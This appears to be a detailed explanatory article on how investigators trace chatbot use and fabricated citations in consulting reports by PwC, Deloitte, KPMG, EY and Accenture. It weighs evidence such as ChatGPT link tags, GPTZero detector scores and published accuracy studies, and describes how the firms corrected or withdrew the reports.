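The last digit therefore has to be 1, and it is. Passing this test shows only that the number is well formed. The citation has no page number, so a reader would still have to search the book for the claim.

#### The same symptom with two causes

The number at the end of a link can be a trace of a chatbot. In December 2023, an article about devices for people with brain injuries cited an unrelated chemistry paper from 1975. The link led to record number 3 in PubMed, and the article referred to the paper as its third source. A chatbot had presumably made up an address ending in "3", which happened to belong to a real paper.

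Human editors have produced errors that look just like this. From 2018 to 2023, a design problem in Wikipedia's editing software led many of them to accidentally cite low-numbered PubMed records. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a list of Disney television films cited PubMed record number 9, a paper about rat livers. Someone who found that citation today and didn't check its date could easily blame a chatbot.

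Old access dates, which record when somebody last opened a source, are ambiguous for a similar reason. If every reference in a December 2025 article has an access date in December 2024, a chatbot may have written the article and got the year wrong, or the editor may have copied the references from an older article.

#### How editors search for traces

Wikipedia's search engine can look through the code of its articles as well as the visible text. Editors type "insource:" followed by the exact text in quotation marks:

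`insource:"utm_source=chatgpt.com"`

The search lists pages that contain the tag. Editors have similar searches for Copilot and Grok tags, and one for dates in which "XX" replaces the month and day.

One article with a tagged link was about the rugby league coach Sam Burgess. The link led to a Guardian interview with him from February 2025. Like PwC's Energy Monitor link, it pointed to a suitable source from a real publication.

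These searches find only the traces that nobody has removed. They can also turn up pages where editors discuss the traces, so a person has to check each result.

### Searching a report for traces

The same method works on a PDF, with a few adjustments.

1. Search for short pieces of text, such as "utm_", "chatgpt", "copilot", "grok", "oaicite" and "turn0". A long address often runs over two lines, and a search for all of it may then fail.

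2. Look at the links behind the words. In *Agentic AI*, the addresses are not visible on the page, so a text search would miss any tags in them. Pointing at a link with the mouse usually shows its address.

3. Save the file and note the reference number before contacting the publisher. A publisher can replace a PDF without notice, and PwC has already put a revised version of its mobility report online.

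4. Delete the tag, open the page and compare it with the claim, as for any other source.

5. Count the references that have a trace. One tagged link among the 18 or so sources in PwC's report on cybersecurity is direct evidence about that link only. The other references could have come from ChatGPT, from another chatbot or from a person.

A trace is a good reason to look more closely at the whole document, and it becomes more informative in combination with other evidence.

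### The European Commission's tagged link

In November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about a tagged link in the European Commission's reply to a request for access to documents. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL said the reply showed that ChatGPT had generated "at least one link".

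The background was a dispute over the Commission's own statements about AI. In May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement and look for impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the ICCL, argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document and name the tool, even if their staff have checked the output. The tag is enough to support this argument because it shows that somebody probably used ChatGPT at some stage. The ICCL also argued that chatbots make mistakes, while EU institutions have a duty to inform the public correctly. The ICCL would have needed an error in the reply to show that the Commission had failed in that duty,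 and RTÉ does not report one.

A Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight, and that the Commission has its own GPT tool. The Commission had last updated its internal guidelines in May 2025. None of this explains the link, whose tag refers to OpenAI's public chatbot. An employee may have used that chatbot instead of the internal tool, or copied the link from someone who had. The claim of human oversight is also hard to test, because a link looks the same whether or not anybody read the page.

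The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In spring 2026, she described three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by outside experts who assess applications for EU funding, and possible gaps between the EU's AI Act and a related code of practice.

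The inquiry into outside experts comes closest to the ICCL's demand. On 30 October 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve how it records those experts' use of AI. The request does not cover the Commission's own replies to the public.

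## Deciding whether a person or an AI made the error

Most of the errors in the PwC reports carry no chatbot trace, so GPTZero judges their origin by sorting them into errors typical of people and errors typical of AI, and by running the text through its AI text detector.

### GPTZero's sorting of errors

GPTZero attributes spelling mistakes, wrong citation numbers, incomplete web addresses and other typing or copying errors to people. It attributes vibe citations to AI, and considers confused statistics and unrelated sources characteristic of AI. Errors that either a person or an AI could make are ambiguous.

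| Error | Report | GPTZero's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same subtitle and paragraph on pages 4 and 10 | 1 | Human |
| Same footnote number twice in one sentence | 1 | Human |
| Missing letter in "Hat percentage" | 2 | Human |
| Reference 5 missing | 3 | Human |
| Three points repeated word for word in a chart | 3 | Human |
| Publisher listed as both author and publisher | 1 | Ambiguous |
| "Ferris, N" listed twice as an author | 3 | Ambiguous |
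| Attack on Mumbai's power grid dated 2021, not 2020 | 3 | Ambiguous |
| Charging points apparently confused with car sales | 2 | AI |
| Paper on air quality in Riyadh that does not exist | 3 | AI |

The missing reference 5 is probably GPTZero's misreading, but its other examples of human error are convincing. Language models rarely drop a letter from a common word. *Transforming Governance* also has slips that GPTZero does not list. On page 4, PwC writes "Policies developed isolation", without "in", and on page 7 it abbreviates the E-Government Development Index as "EDGI" instead of "EGDI".

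In that report, footnotes 7 to 10 are on page 7 and footnotes 1 to 6 are on page 8. Switching the two pages would put the notes in order, so somebody probably swapped the pages late in production and forgot to renumber the notes.

These errors suggest that people worked on the document, but not that they wrote it. Someone could have pasted the same AI-written paragraph onto two pages.

The ambiguous errors also have ordinary explanations. Five of the seven unnumbered references in *Transforming Governance* give the publisher's name twice, once as the author. A citation manager does this when the author and publisher fields contain the same name, and a chatbot can imitate the format. In the Mumbai error, either a writer or a language model could have taken the year from a later news article.

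GPTZero's category of AI errors is the hardest to defend, because its article gives no figures for how often people and chatbots make each kind of error. GPTZero says that misreading the visual elements of a web page is "indicative of AI use", but it seems to have misread a chart of car sales while making that accusation. One citation can also contain both human and AI errors. The DOI cited for the Riyadh paper is missing a digit, which on its own would count as a human typing error.

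### The argument from density

GPTZero argues that the density of human and AI errors "strongly suggests" that PwC did not fully vet the reports. From this it infers a lack of oversight and a reliance on AI-generated text.

The inference about vetting is sound. A few slips survive most reviews, and GPTZero's own article places one of the Australian surveys in "New South Whales". A large number is harder to excuse. Suppose that a reviewer catches 80% of obvious slips. If ten remain in the published version, the draft must have had about fifty:

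10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50

Few drafts of a 16-page report are that bad, so a hasty review, or none, is a more likely explanation. Anyone who read *Transforming Governance* from beginning to end should also have noticed that it repeats a whole paragraph.

However, GPTZero lists examples of errors and does not measure how often they occur, so the four reports may be no worse than PwC's usual work. To show that their error rate was unusually high, someone would have to count the errors per page and compare the result with similar reports, ideally including some that PwC published before ChatGPT.

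The inference about AI is weak. A careless review misses errors whether a person or an AI made them, and GPTZero attributes to people many of the errors it counts towards the density. Proofreading is also a separate job from fact-checking, so a proofreader could have corrected every typing error in the reports without opening a source.

### What an AI text detector measures

The first version of GPTZero's detector, released in January 2023, measured how predictable a text's words were and how much its sentences varied. The company replaced it that autumn with a neural network. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the current detector as a classifier trained on large collections of human and AI text.

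An AI text detector learns from examples labelled by origin. GPTZero's detector calculates the probability that a text is "AI", "mixed" or "human" and chooses the most probable class. It has no access to drafts or to the writer's computer. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can point to the matching passage in another document, a text detector can only indicate that the wording resembles its training examples.

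#### What the 84% means

GPTZero published three results for *Transforming Governance*:

- The whole report has an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated.
- Without the end matter, which includes the references, the chance is 100%.
- Page eight, with the case studies about Citizen Pulse, is "100% AI-written".

GPTZero's detector gave the class "AI" a probability of 84% for the whole report and divided the other 16% between "mixed" and "human". The percentage is the detector's confidence in its classification of the entire text, as GPTZero explains on a help page. It does not mean that AI wrote 84% of the text.

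GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of an article that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished. The detector returned 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human, so it correctly labelled the article "mixed". The 4% does not measure how many sentences came from ChatGPT.

The detector's score for the PwC report rose from 84% to 100% without the end matter, probably because references and contact details don't read like ordinary prose and made the detector less confident. The change is easy to misread as a sign that AI wrote the body of the report and people wrote the remaining 16%, especially since "100% AI-written" sounds like a share of the page.

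Some detectors report the share of a document that involved AI. A score of 50% from Pangram, a rival of GPTZero, means that half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing. GPTZero keeps its confidence separate from the share of AI-written sentences because a single figure of 50% could mean either that there is a 50% chance AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it.

Even a GPTZero score of 100% can be wrong. GPTZero's help page lists error rates of less than 2% for "highly confident" results, about 10% for "moderately confident" ones, and 14% or more for "uncertain" ones. The three PwC scores are also not independent evidence, because the same program produced them from overlapping text.

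The detector's "AI" class also includes human writing that an AI has rewritten, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). So even if the detector classified *Transforming Governance* correctly, a consultant could have written the first draft.

### How accurate the detectors are

In 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 early AI-text detectors and found that none reached 80% accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call such studies out of date because the tools they tested relied on older techniques.

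For their test, Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres from news to résumés, and had four language models write matching versions. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays from 2020 to 2022, when applicants had little or no access to ChatGPT. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 306 paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had Gemini 3 Flash write new ones from the full articles. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test with 200 human texts and a set of texts from recent models.

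| Test of GPTZero | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0.7% | 0.2% to 3%, depending on the model |
| Isley and colleagues | 0.1% to 0.3% | Not measured |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | About 15% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% |

The figures from Isley and colleagues include only "AI" results with high confidence. When the researchers also included "mixed" results and lower confidence levels, the false positive rate rose to between 1.0% and 1.6%. They found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a common complaint about older detectors. GPTZero gave them free access to its software.

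If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 reports, then at the rates Jabarian and Imas found, GPTZero would flag at least 97 of them and about 6 of the other 900. About 94% of its flags would be correct. A flag from a good text detector is therefore much more reliable than one from most citation checkers, which often flag sound references.

#### Rival detectors

Pangram did best in the test by Jabarian and Imas, with almost no errors of either kind. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked it first of seven detectors, with a score of 0.982. GPTZero scored 0.909, and Originality.ai, another commercial detector, scored 0.897.

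Originality.ai showed opposite weaknesses in the two studies. Jabarian and Imas found that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human texts but missed 37% of texts written by the model Claude Opus 4. In the ranking, it tended to label human writing as AI. A detector's error rates evidently depend on the texts and settings used to test it.

Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero classified as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and flagged only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human. The comparison does not show which detector was right, because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the disputed articles.

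#### Edited and disguised text

Detectors have the most trouble with text that combines human and AI work. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 49% of those from 2023 to 2025, while Pangram flagged 64% and 80%, respectively. The researchers conclude that a score can't show how much of the ideas or effort came from the author.

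Pangram was less consistent in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it labelled as fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

Programs called humanizers reword AI text to avoid detection. After Jabarian and Imas used one, the detector GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI texts in most genres. It missed 96% after Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer. A low GPTZero score would therefore not have ruled out AI use in PwC's reports.

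#### The untested genre

None of these tests included consulting reports. Karr and colleagues found that texts with many long words and academic terms tended to get higher scores, which could be a problem for consultants. But that analysis mixed original and AI-rewritten abstracts, so it does not prove that jargon alone causes false positives. GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, even in political science and theology, which is reassuring. Running it on PwC reports from before November 2022 would test more directly whether it wrongly flags consultants' writing.

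GPTZero's article also relies on human judgement of style. It cites the claim that Citizen Pulse is "a promise to honour each voice" as an example of AI-generated abstraction. Consultants wrote sentences like that before ChatGPT, and people are worse than software at distinguishing AI writing from human writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays that GPTZero had classified as human or AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

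### The claimed correlation

GPTZero says its findings "once again reveal a correlation" between fabricated citations, high detector scores and false claims. It says the four PwC reports its citation checker flagged also "tend to be" classified as AI-generated or mixed and to contain claims that their sources don't support. The Decoder presented this as a ranking, saying the reports with the highest AI scores had the most false sources.

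To find a correlation between suspect citations and high scores, GPTZero would need to know how often reports with sound citations also get high scores. It chose all four reports by searching for suspect citations, so they don't provide that comparison.

Four reports could easily fit the pattern by chance. GPTZero classified 53.7% of the 2025 admissions essays in the study by Isley and colleagues as "AI" or "mixed", at any confidence level. If the same were true of consulting reports, the chance that four reports picked without regard to their citations would all get one of these labels would be:

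0.537 × 0.537 × 0.537 × 0.537 ≈ 0.08

The chance that all four would get one of the labels is 8%. But GPTZero claims only a tendency, and the chance that at least three would get one is 37%. Consulting reports may differ from admissions essays, but the calculation shows why GPTZero needs a comparison group.

The third part of the claim has the same problem. GPTZero looked for false claims in reports it already suspected and picked out the clearest failures. It published no equivalent search of reports with sound citations.

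The words "once again" refer to earlier investigations, but these don't supply the missing evidence. The KPMG report on customer experience is another example of the combination, and it was also found by an automated search. GPTZero found that 28 of the report's 45 citations had paraphrased titles or false details and that 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. (City AM's figure of 40 fake titles evidently combines the two groups.) GPTZero also considered about half of the cited claims fake or misattributed.

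A link between AI writing and fabricated citations is still plausible, because a chatbot can produce both in one answer. The audit by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence, because it found more untraceable references in scientific papers whose wording suggested AI use. To test the link in consulting, a researcher could run both of GPTZero's tools on a random sample of reports and have people who don't know the scores check the claims.

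### The evidence for each report

The grades in this table show how strongly each item suggests someone used AI at some stage. "Strong" means the item is hard to explain without AI, and "moderate" means AI is the likelier explanation. "Weak" means people or ordinary software often produce the same thing.

| Evidence | 1. *Transforming Governance* | 2. *Shaping the GCC Mobility Landscape* | 3. *Building a Cyber-Resilient eMobility Ecosystem* | 4. *Agentic AI* |
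|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Moderate: two | Moderate: one | Strong: one | None |
| ChatGPT tag | None reported | None reported | Strong: one link | None reported |
| Metadata titles | None reported | None reported | None reported | Weak: many |
| Unsupported or contradicted claims | Weak: four | Weak: three | Weak: three | Weak: three |
| Detector score | Moderate: 84%, or 100% without end matter | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

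The detector's score would get a higher grade if someone had tested the detector on consulting reports. GPTZero's statement about what reports 2 to 4 "tend to be" is too general to grade.

### Three separate questions

#### Did anyone use AI?

For the cybersecurity report, almost certainly. It contains a link that ChatGPT supplied and a detailed reference to a paper that does not exist.

AI very probably made the errors in *Transforming Governance*. The 100% score does not cover the references, so the fabricated citations are separate evidence, and both point to AI. AI probably also made the error in the mobility report, since a typing error cannot turn one set of authors into another.

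It is unclear whether a person or an AI made the errors in *Agentic AI*. GPTZero judged none of its citations to be fabricated, the metadata titles could come from pasted links, and a careless person could have attached the wrong footnotes.

#### Did AI write the text?

The evidence is best for *Transforming Governance*. The detector's score fits either a chatbot's draft or a human draft that a chatbot rewrote. The typing errors and misplaced footnotes suggest that people also worked on the document. Neither the score nor the errors show how the work was divided between people and the chatbot.

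In the other reports, the tag and the fabricated citations concern only the references, so they leave this question open.

PwC could determine from its own records whether a person or an AI made the error. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the author's explanation before acting on a detector's result. GPTZero also advises against using its detector as the only basis for punishing a student.

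#### Did anyone check it?

Reading the sources would have exposed the errors, so nobody checked the sources effectively, at least for the claims GPTZero examined. The evidence can't show whether PwC skipped the review or did it badly.

This conclusion doesn't depend on who made the errors. It applies equally to *Agentic AI*, where the use of AI is unproven.

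## Reporting the errors and getting them corrected

A list of suspect footnotes is unproven until it has been independently checked. Before publishing the list, a careful investigator saves a copy of the document, has someone else repeat the checks, asks the organisations named in the disputed claims about those claims, and gives the publisher a chance to reply.

### From a list to a finding

The first step is to save the document, because publishers often change or remove a file once they hear of a problem. The investigator can work from a copy on their own computer, but a copy in the Wayback Machine is harder for the publisher to dispute because an outside organisation made and dated it.

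Copies also ensure that everyone checks the same text. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) gives the length of Deloitte's report for the Australian government as 237 pages, while GPTZero gives it as 234. They may have used different versions, because Deloitte replaced the report after its errors became public.

The second party should work from the document and its sources, not from the first checker's notes. Anyone who relied on GPTZero's article about PwC would have repeated its mistake about reference 5. The second party should also be independent of the first checker. GPTZero says a historian with a PhD on its team verified its list of hallucinated citations in the Deloitte report. That helps catch software errors, but it is still an internal check, while the Financial Times checked the PwC findings from outside.

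Outside reporting can also bring out new evidence. In a Financial Times interview quoted by eWeek, GPTZero's Paul Esau said PwC had cited the same fact, that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents, "three times in two pages" with a different source each time. Esau said no human would do this. But several consultants who each wrote a section easily could, so the repetition is better evidence that nobody edited the sections together than that AI wrote them.

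#### Asking the organisations named

It helps to ask the organisations that a report describes. For example, in the Financial Times' *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, spokespeople for four organisations responded to statements about them in KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents.

| Organisation | What KPMG said its AI agents do | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, a Swiss bank | Work across investment advice, risk management and compliance | "factually incorrect" |
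| Swiss Federal Railways | Help passengers to plan, book and improve journeys | "not accurate" |
| Transport for London | Predict congestion and personalise updates for commuters | "misleading" |
| NHS Greater Manchester | Predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals | "doesn't really align" with the apparent source |

The replies differ in strength. UBS and the Swiss railway rejected the statements outright, while calling a statement "misleading" leaves room for some truth. The NHS spokesperson compared KPMG's statement with a press release about an AI tool for lung cancer, but is not quoted on whether the NHS uses such agents. The Next Web's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026) omits these differences and refers only to "false claims" about UBS, the NHS and Transport for London.

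An organisation's direct denial that it uses a product is much stronger evidence than a footnote that doesn't mention it, because the organisation should know what it uses. GPTZero's article on PwC quotes no reply from any of the four governments said to use Citizen Pulse. Its finding about the product therefore depends on a lack of public evidence, and an answer from a Danish or Australian official could strengthen or overturn it.

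A supposed author can also confirm whether a cited paper exists. In a report for a government client, Deloitte's Canadian firm attributed an academic paper to the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy. She told the Independent, a Canadian news outlet, that the paper does not exist, according to Fortune (2025).

#### Giving the publisher a chance to reply

The publisher needs the list of errors, with page and footnote numbers, and enough time to check them. It may reply with corrections to the investigator's findings. For instance, PwC could have said whether its figure for Chinese charging points included private chargers, which would have changed the verdict on that claim.

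It is safer to present the errors separately from any theory about their cause. A publisher can't easily dispute that a cited paper is missing from a journal, but it can deny that AI was responsible, and only the publisher has the drafts. If one accusation combines the errors with the AI claim, the denial can draw attention away from the errors.

### PwC's reply

PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that accuracy mattered to it and that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin. A longer version of the statement, which eWeek quotes from City AM, specifies that these citations were "in the reports mentioned". In that version, PwC also said that, consistent with its "approach to Responsible AI", it had "quality control processes for research and content development" and expected all its people to follow them.

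PwC neither confirmed nor denied that its staff had used AI. It said it had quality control processes, but not whether anyone had followed them for these reports. It did not explain how the errors got in or mention Citizen Pulse, although the claims about the four governments were the most serious part of GPTZero's findings.

In the revised mobility report, PwC also changed some of the claims, including the size of China's charging network and the date of a population forecast, although the phrase "supporting citations" implies that only the footnotes needed attention.

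### What has happened to the four reports

| Report | Known status |
|---|---|
| 1. *Transforming Governance* | No correction or withdrawal known |
| 2. *Shaping the GCC Mobility Landscape* | Revised in or before August 2026 |
| 3. *Building a Cyber-Resilient eMobility Ecosystem* | No correction or withdrawal known |
| 4. *Agentic AI* | No correction or withdrawal known |

Prickett, writing for the trade publication Compliance Week, described PwC as "reassessing" all four reports, which could mean anything from replacing a few links to withdrawing a report. On 9 August 2026, TechRadar found no direct indication of whether PwC had taken any action.

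There has been no news about three of the reports, but PwC could have replaced the files without announcing it. Comparing each reference in a copy saved in July with the current file would show any changes.

Readers can't tell from the label "Last reviewed: August 2026" on the revised mobility report that PwC has changed any numbers. PwC has also hosted both versions, so someone following an old link could still download the faulty one. To correct the report properly, PwC would need to replace the old file or mark it as out of date, and list each change with the reason for it.

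PwC also has to correct the copies. Changing the English PDF of *Agentic AI*, for example, does nothing for readers of the Japanese translation.

### How other consulting firms responded

GPTZero has counted the bad citations in each of these cases, although its software did not find the first one.

| Publisher and subject | How the errors came to light | Hallucinated citations, by GPTZero's count | What the publisher did |
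|---|---|---:|---|
| Deloitte Australia, welfare | A university researcher | 19 of 141 (13%) | Replaced the report and refunded part of the fee |
| EY Canada, loyalty programmes | GPTZero | 16 of 27 (59%) | Withdrew the report |
| KPMG, AI agents | GPTZero | 28 of 45 (62%) | Removed the report from websites |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | GPTZero | 4 of about 104 (4%) | Revised at least one report |
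| Accenture and IE University, agriculture | GPTZero | 15 of 89 (17%) | Accenture promised a corrected version |

EY and KPMG withdrew reports in which more than half the citations were bad, while the other firms revised theirs. This makes practical sense because an editor can replace four references, but a report that loses 16 of its 27 sources needs new research. But five cases are too few to establish a rule. The counts are also not strictly comparable, because the EY figure covers sources that do not exist, while the KPMG figure includes garbled references to real ones.

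The share of hallucinated citations is also a poor indicator of how many claims are wrong. PwC has by far the lowest share in the table, but most of the errors GPTZero found in PwC's reports were unsupported citations, which the share doesn't include.

#### Deloitte

In the Australian case, Christopher Rudge, the health and welfare law researcher who spotted the invented book, told journalists the report was "full of fabricated references". The Australian Financial Review published the first story in late August 2025. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. This is more serious than a bad footnote because it misstates what a judge said.

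Deloitte's new version, dated 26 September, appeared on the government's website a week later. Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. It removed the false quotation and the non-existent works, and explained in a section headed "Report Update" that this version replaced the one from July. This correction is the most informative of the five, although Paoli says it was published quietly.

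Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, a payment GPTZero puts at 98,000 Australian dollars. Senator Barbara Pocock said it should return the whole fee, about 290,000 US dollars. The government had paid for Deloitte's report, but PwC gave its four reports away, so no client could ask for a refund.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem a few weeks later, in a health plan that cost $1.6 million, according to The Next Web. The firm announced "a small number of citation corrections" and told Fortune that it had not written the report with AI but had used it "selectively" to support some of the citations. PwC's phrase "limited number of supporting citations" closely resembles this wording.

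Both Deloitte firms said the corrections did not affect their findings. That can be true if the findings depend on other evidence, such as the consultants' own data. Readers can judge this only if the publisher shows which sources each finding depends on, which a corrected reference list does not do.

#### EY and KPMG

Of the 27 sources cited in EY Canada's report, 16 did not exist, and GPTZero found four more that "may not exist online", according to Raconteur. EY withdrew the report in May 2026.

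KPMG's turn came a month later. Only five of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to the breakdown from GPTZero that eMarketer's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* quotes. Several of the errors described by City AM are easy to recognise without any software:

- KPMG cited a 2019 press release from the East Japan Railway Company as evidence of AI agents, although the term "agentic AI" became widely known only in 2024.
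- It credited a blog post about Transport for London to Transport for London itself, when a blogger in Surrey had written it.
- It cited "KPMG research" for the statement that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey, published in the same month, gives 71%.

Outsiders can often find a wrong survey figure only by searching, but KPMG's staff could have asked the colleagues who ran the survey.

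UBS said it would ask KPMG to remove the false statements. KPMG took the report down from some of its websites and said it was investigating how it came to be published. Copies may remain on other sites because KPMG firms in several countries had distributed the report with their own contact details. A reader who finds one will see no sign that KPMG has withdrawn the report.

#### Accenture

The Financial Times reported on Accenture on 4 November 2026, according to 中新经纬's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The newspaper examined a 2025 paper on agricultural policy that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University in Spain. According to the paper, AI detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but GPTZero found that the cited study was about cocoa growing in Africa.

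GPTZero also flagged 7 of 102 citations in one research paper and 9 of 54 in another, bringing the total to 31 of 245, or 13%. Accenture researchers had posted both papers on arXiv, but neither was an official company publication. The headline of Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) attributes all 31 to a single report. The article itself corrects this and warns against describing them as 31 non-existent studies, because GPTZero also counts real publications cited with wrong authors, titles or dates.

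Accenture said its review of the agriculture paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached this conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. IE University said its authors were checking the sources and data and would correct any confirmed errors.

Accenture could be right that the cause was human error. Toby Murray, who helps select papers for a computer security conference, wrote in May 2026 that people were already treating minor errors in references as hallucinations when the cause was "entirely unclear". He noted that ordinary tools such as Google Scholar also produce faulty citations. But human error does not rule out AI, because an employee who pastes in a chatbot's reference without checking it has also made a human error. Outsiders cannot give Accenture's conclusion much weight until it describes what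 it looked at, such as drafts or the authors' notes. Whatever the cause, Accenture accepts that the paper needs correcting.

### Chatbots that repeated PwC's claims

GPTZero published screenshots of the AI services Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeating what it calls fake claims from PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem*. GPTZero argues that a false claim can spread this way even if nobody reads the report, as long as search programs can find it and its wording is close to a user's question.

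Something similar happened after KPMG's report. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper repeated its findings, according to GPTZero, and City AM says ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them too. People also pass such material on, and the Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* notes that other organisations often use consultants' reports to justify a position they have already taken.

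#### What the screenshots show

Each screenshot is evidence that a chatbot gave the answer shown at least once. Three services from different companies gave such answers, so a fault in a single product is an unlikely explanation, and the screenshots are enough to show that the risk is real.

The screenshots can't show how often it happens. GPTZero does not say how many questions it asked or how many answers were free of the false claims. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a patient user may eventually get a screenshot of a rare mistake. Suppose that a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers. The chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts is:

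1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The wording of the question also matters. Someone who asks about AI-driven cybersecurity for charging stations in the Gulf is likely to be shown PwC's report because few other documents cover the subject. Most people would ask a more general question and might get an answer based on better sources.

It can also be hard to prove that a chatbot's answer came from PwC, because an unsupported claim may still be true. For example, the 60% figure for US electric-car owners may come from a genuine survey that PwC failed to cite, and the chatbot could have found it there. A link to PwC's report in the answer would be good evidence, and so would an error found only in that report.

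To measure how common the problem is, a researcher could prepare a fixed set of questions, ask each chatbot every question many times, in a new conversation each time, and calculate the percentage of each chatbot's answers that show the problem. People who did not know which answers were wrong could write the questions, to avoid steering the chatbot towards PwC's report. Repeating the test after PwC corrected the report would show whether the correction had any effect.

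#### Why repeated claims are hard to catch

GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls the result "second-hand hallucinations". For example, a consultant at another firm might ask a chatbot about charging stations, receive one of PwC's claims and cite the PwC report for it. The report exists and contains the claim, so the new citation would pass both an existence check and a claim check. Someone would find the error only by following PwC's footnote to the original source.

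Withdrawing a report removes only one copy of the claim. A chatbot that searches the web may find the corrected version, but it may also find an old PDF, a translation or a news story. If the claim was in a language model's training text, the model can still repeat it without searching.

### Checks before publication

The publisher can check a report with far less work than outsiders can, because the report's writers should still have their sources and can answer questions. Each of these checks would have caught an error in one of the published reports.

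| Check | Error it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Open each DOI and compare the authors and title | PwC's invented paper on air quality in Riyadh |
| Search the source for the exact figure or name | PwC's survey of chief executives, cited to an article that does not mention it |
| Read the passage around the search term | PwC's use of a page on packaging laws for a statement about batteries |
| Replace homepages with the page that holds the evidence | PwC's links to the Danish and Australian government portals |
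| Ask every organisation named as a customer or user | KPMG's statements about UBS and Swiss Federal Railways |
| Compare the firm's own statistics with the original survey | KPMG's 55% instead of 71% |
| Compare the date of the source with the claim | KPMG's 2019 press release about AI agents |
| Find out who wrote the source | The teenage blogger whom PwC cited on JPMorgan |
| Search the links for "utm_" | PwC's link with the ChatGPT tag |
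| Read the finished PDF from beginning to end | The repeated paragraph in *Transforming Governance* |

An editor who noticed the ChatGPT tag before release would have had reason to ask how the writer had compiled the other references, including the invented paper in the same list, even though the tag was not itself an error.

Written rules are not enough. KPMG says it expects staff to provide "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", and PwC has quality control processes, but neither firm has shown that anyone carried out these checks on the reports. An editor could require an evidence sheet with one row for each claim, giving the source, the page and the sentence that supports it. The writer would fill it in while reading, and a colleague who had not worked on the report would check each row against its source.

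Such a sheet would have exposed most of PwC's unsupported citations immediately, because the writer would have had no supporting sentence to copy into it. After publication, Accenture could have used one to show how the errors in its agriculture paper arose, instead of asking readers to trust its review.

An editor could have checked the claims about Citizen Pulse without the sources, by asking the PwC teams responsible for those countries four questions.

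References should be checked again after the last change to the file. In a post reproduced by Tech Times, Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, warned that using a language model to complete or repair LaTeX, the code in which many scientists write their papers, can introduce fabricated citations. An author could therefore check every source, then ask a chatbot to tidy the formatting, and publish a false reference that was not in the draft.
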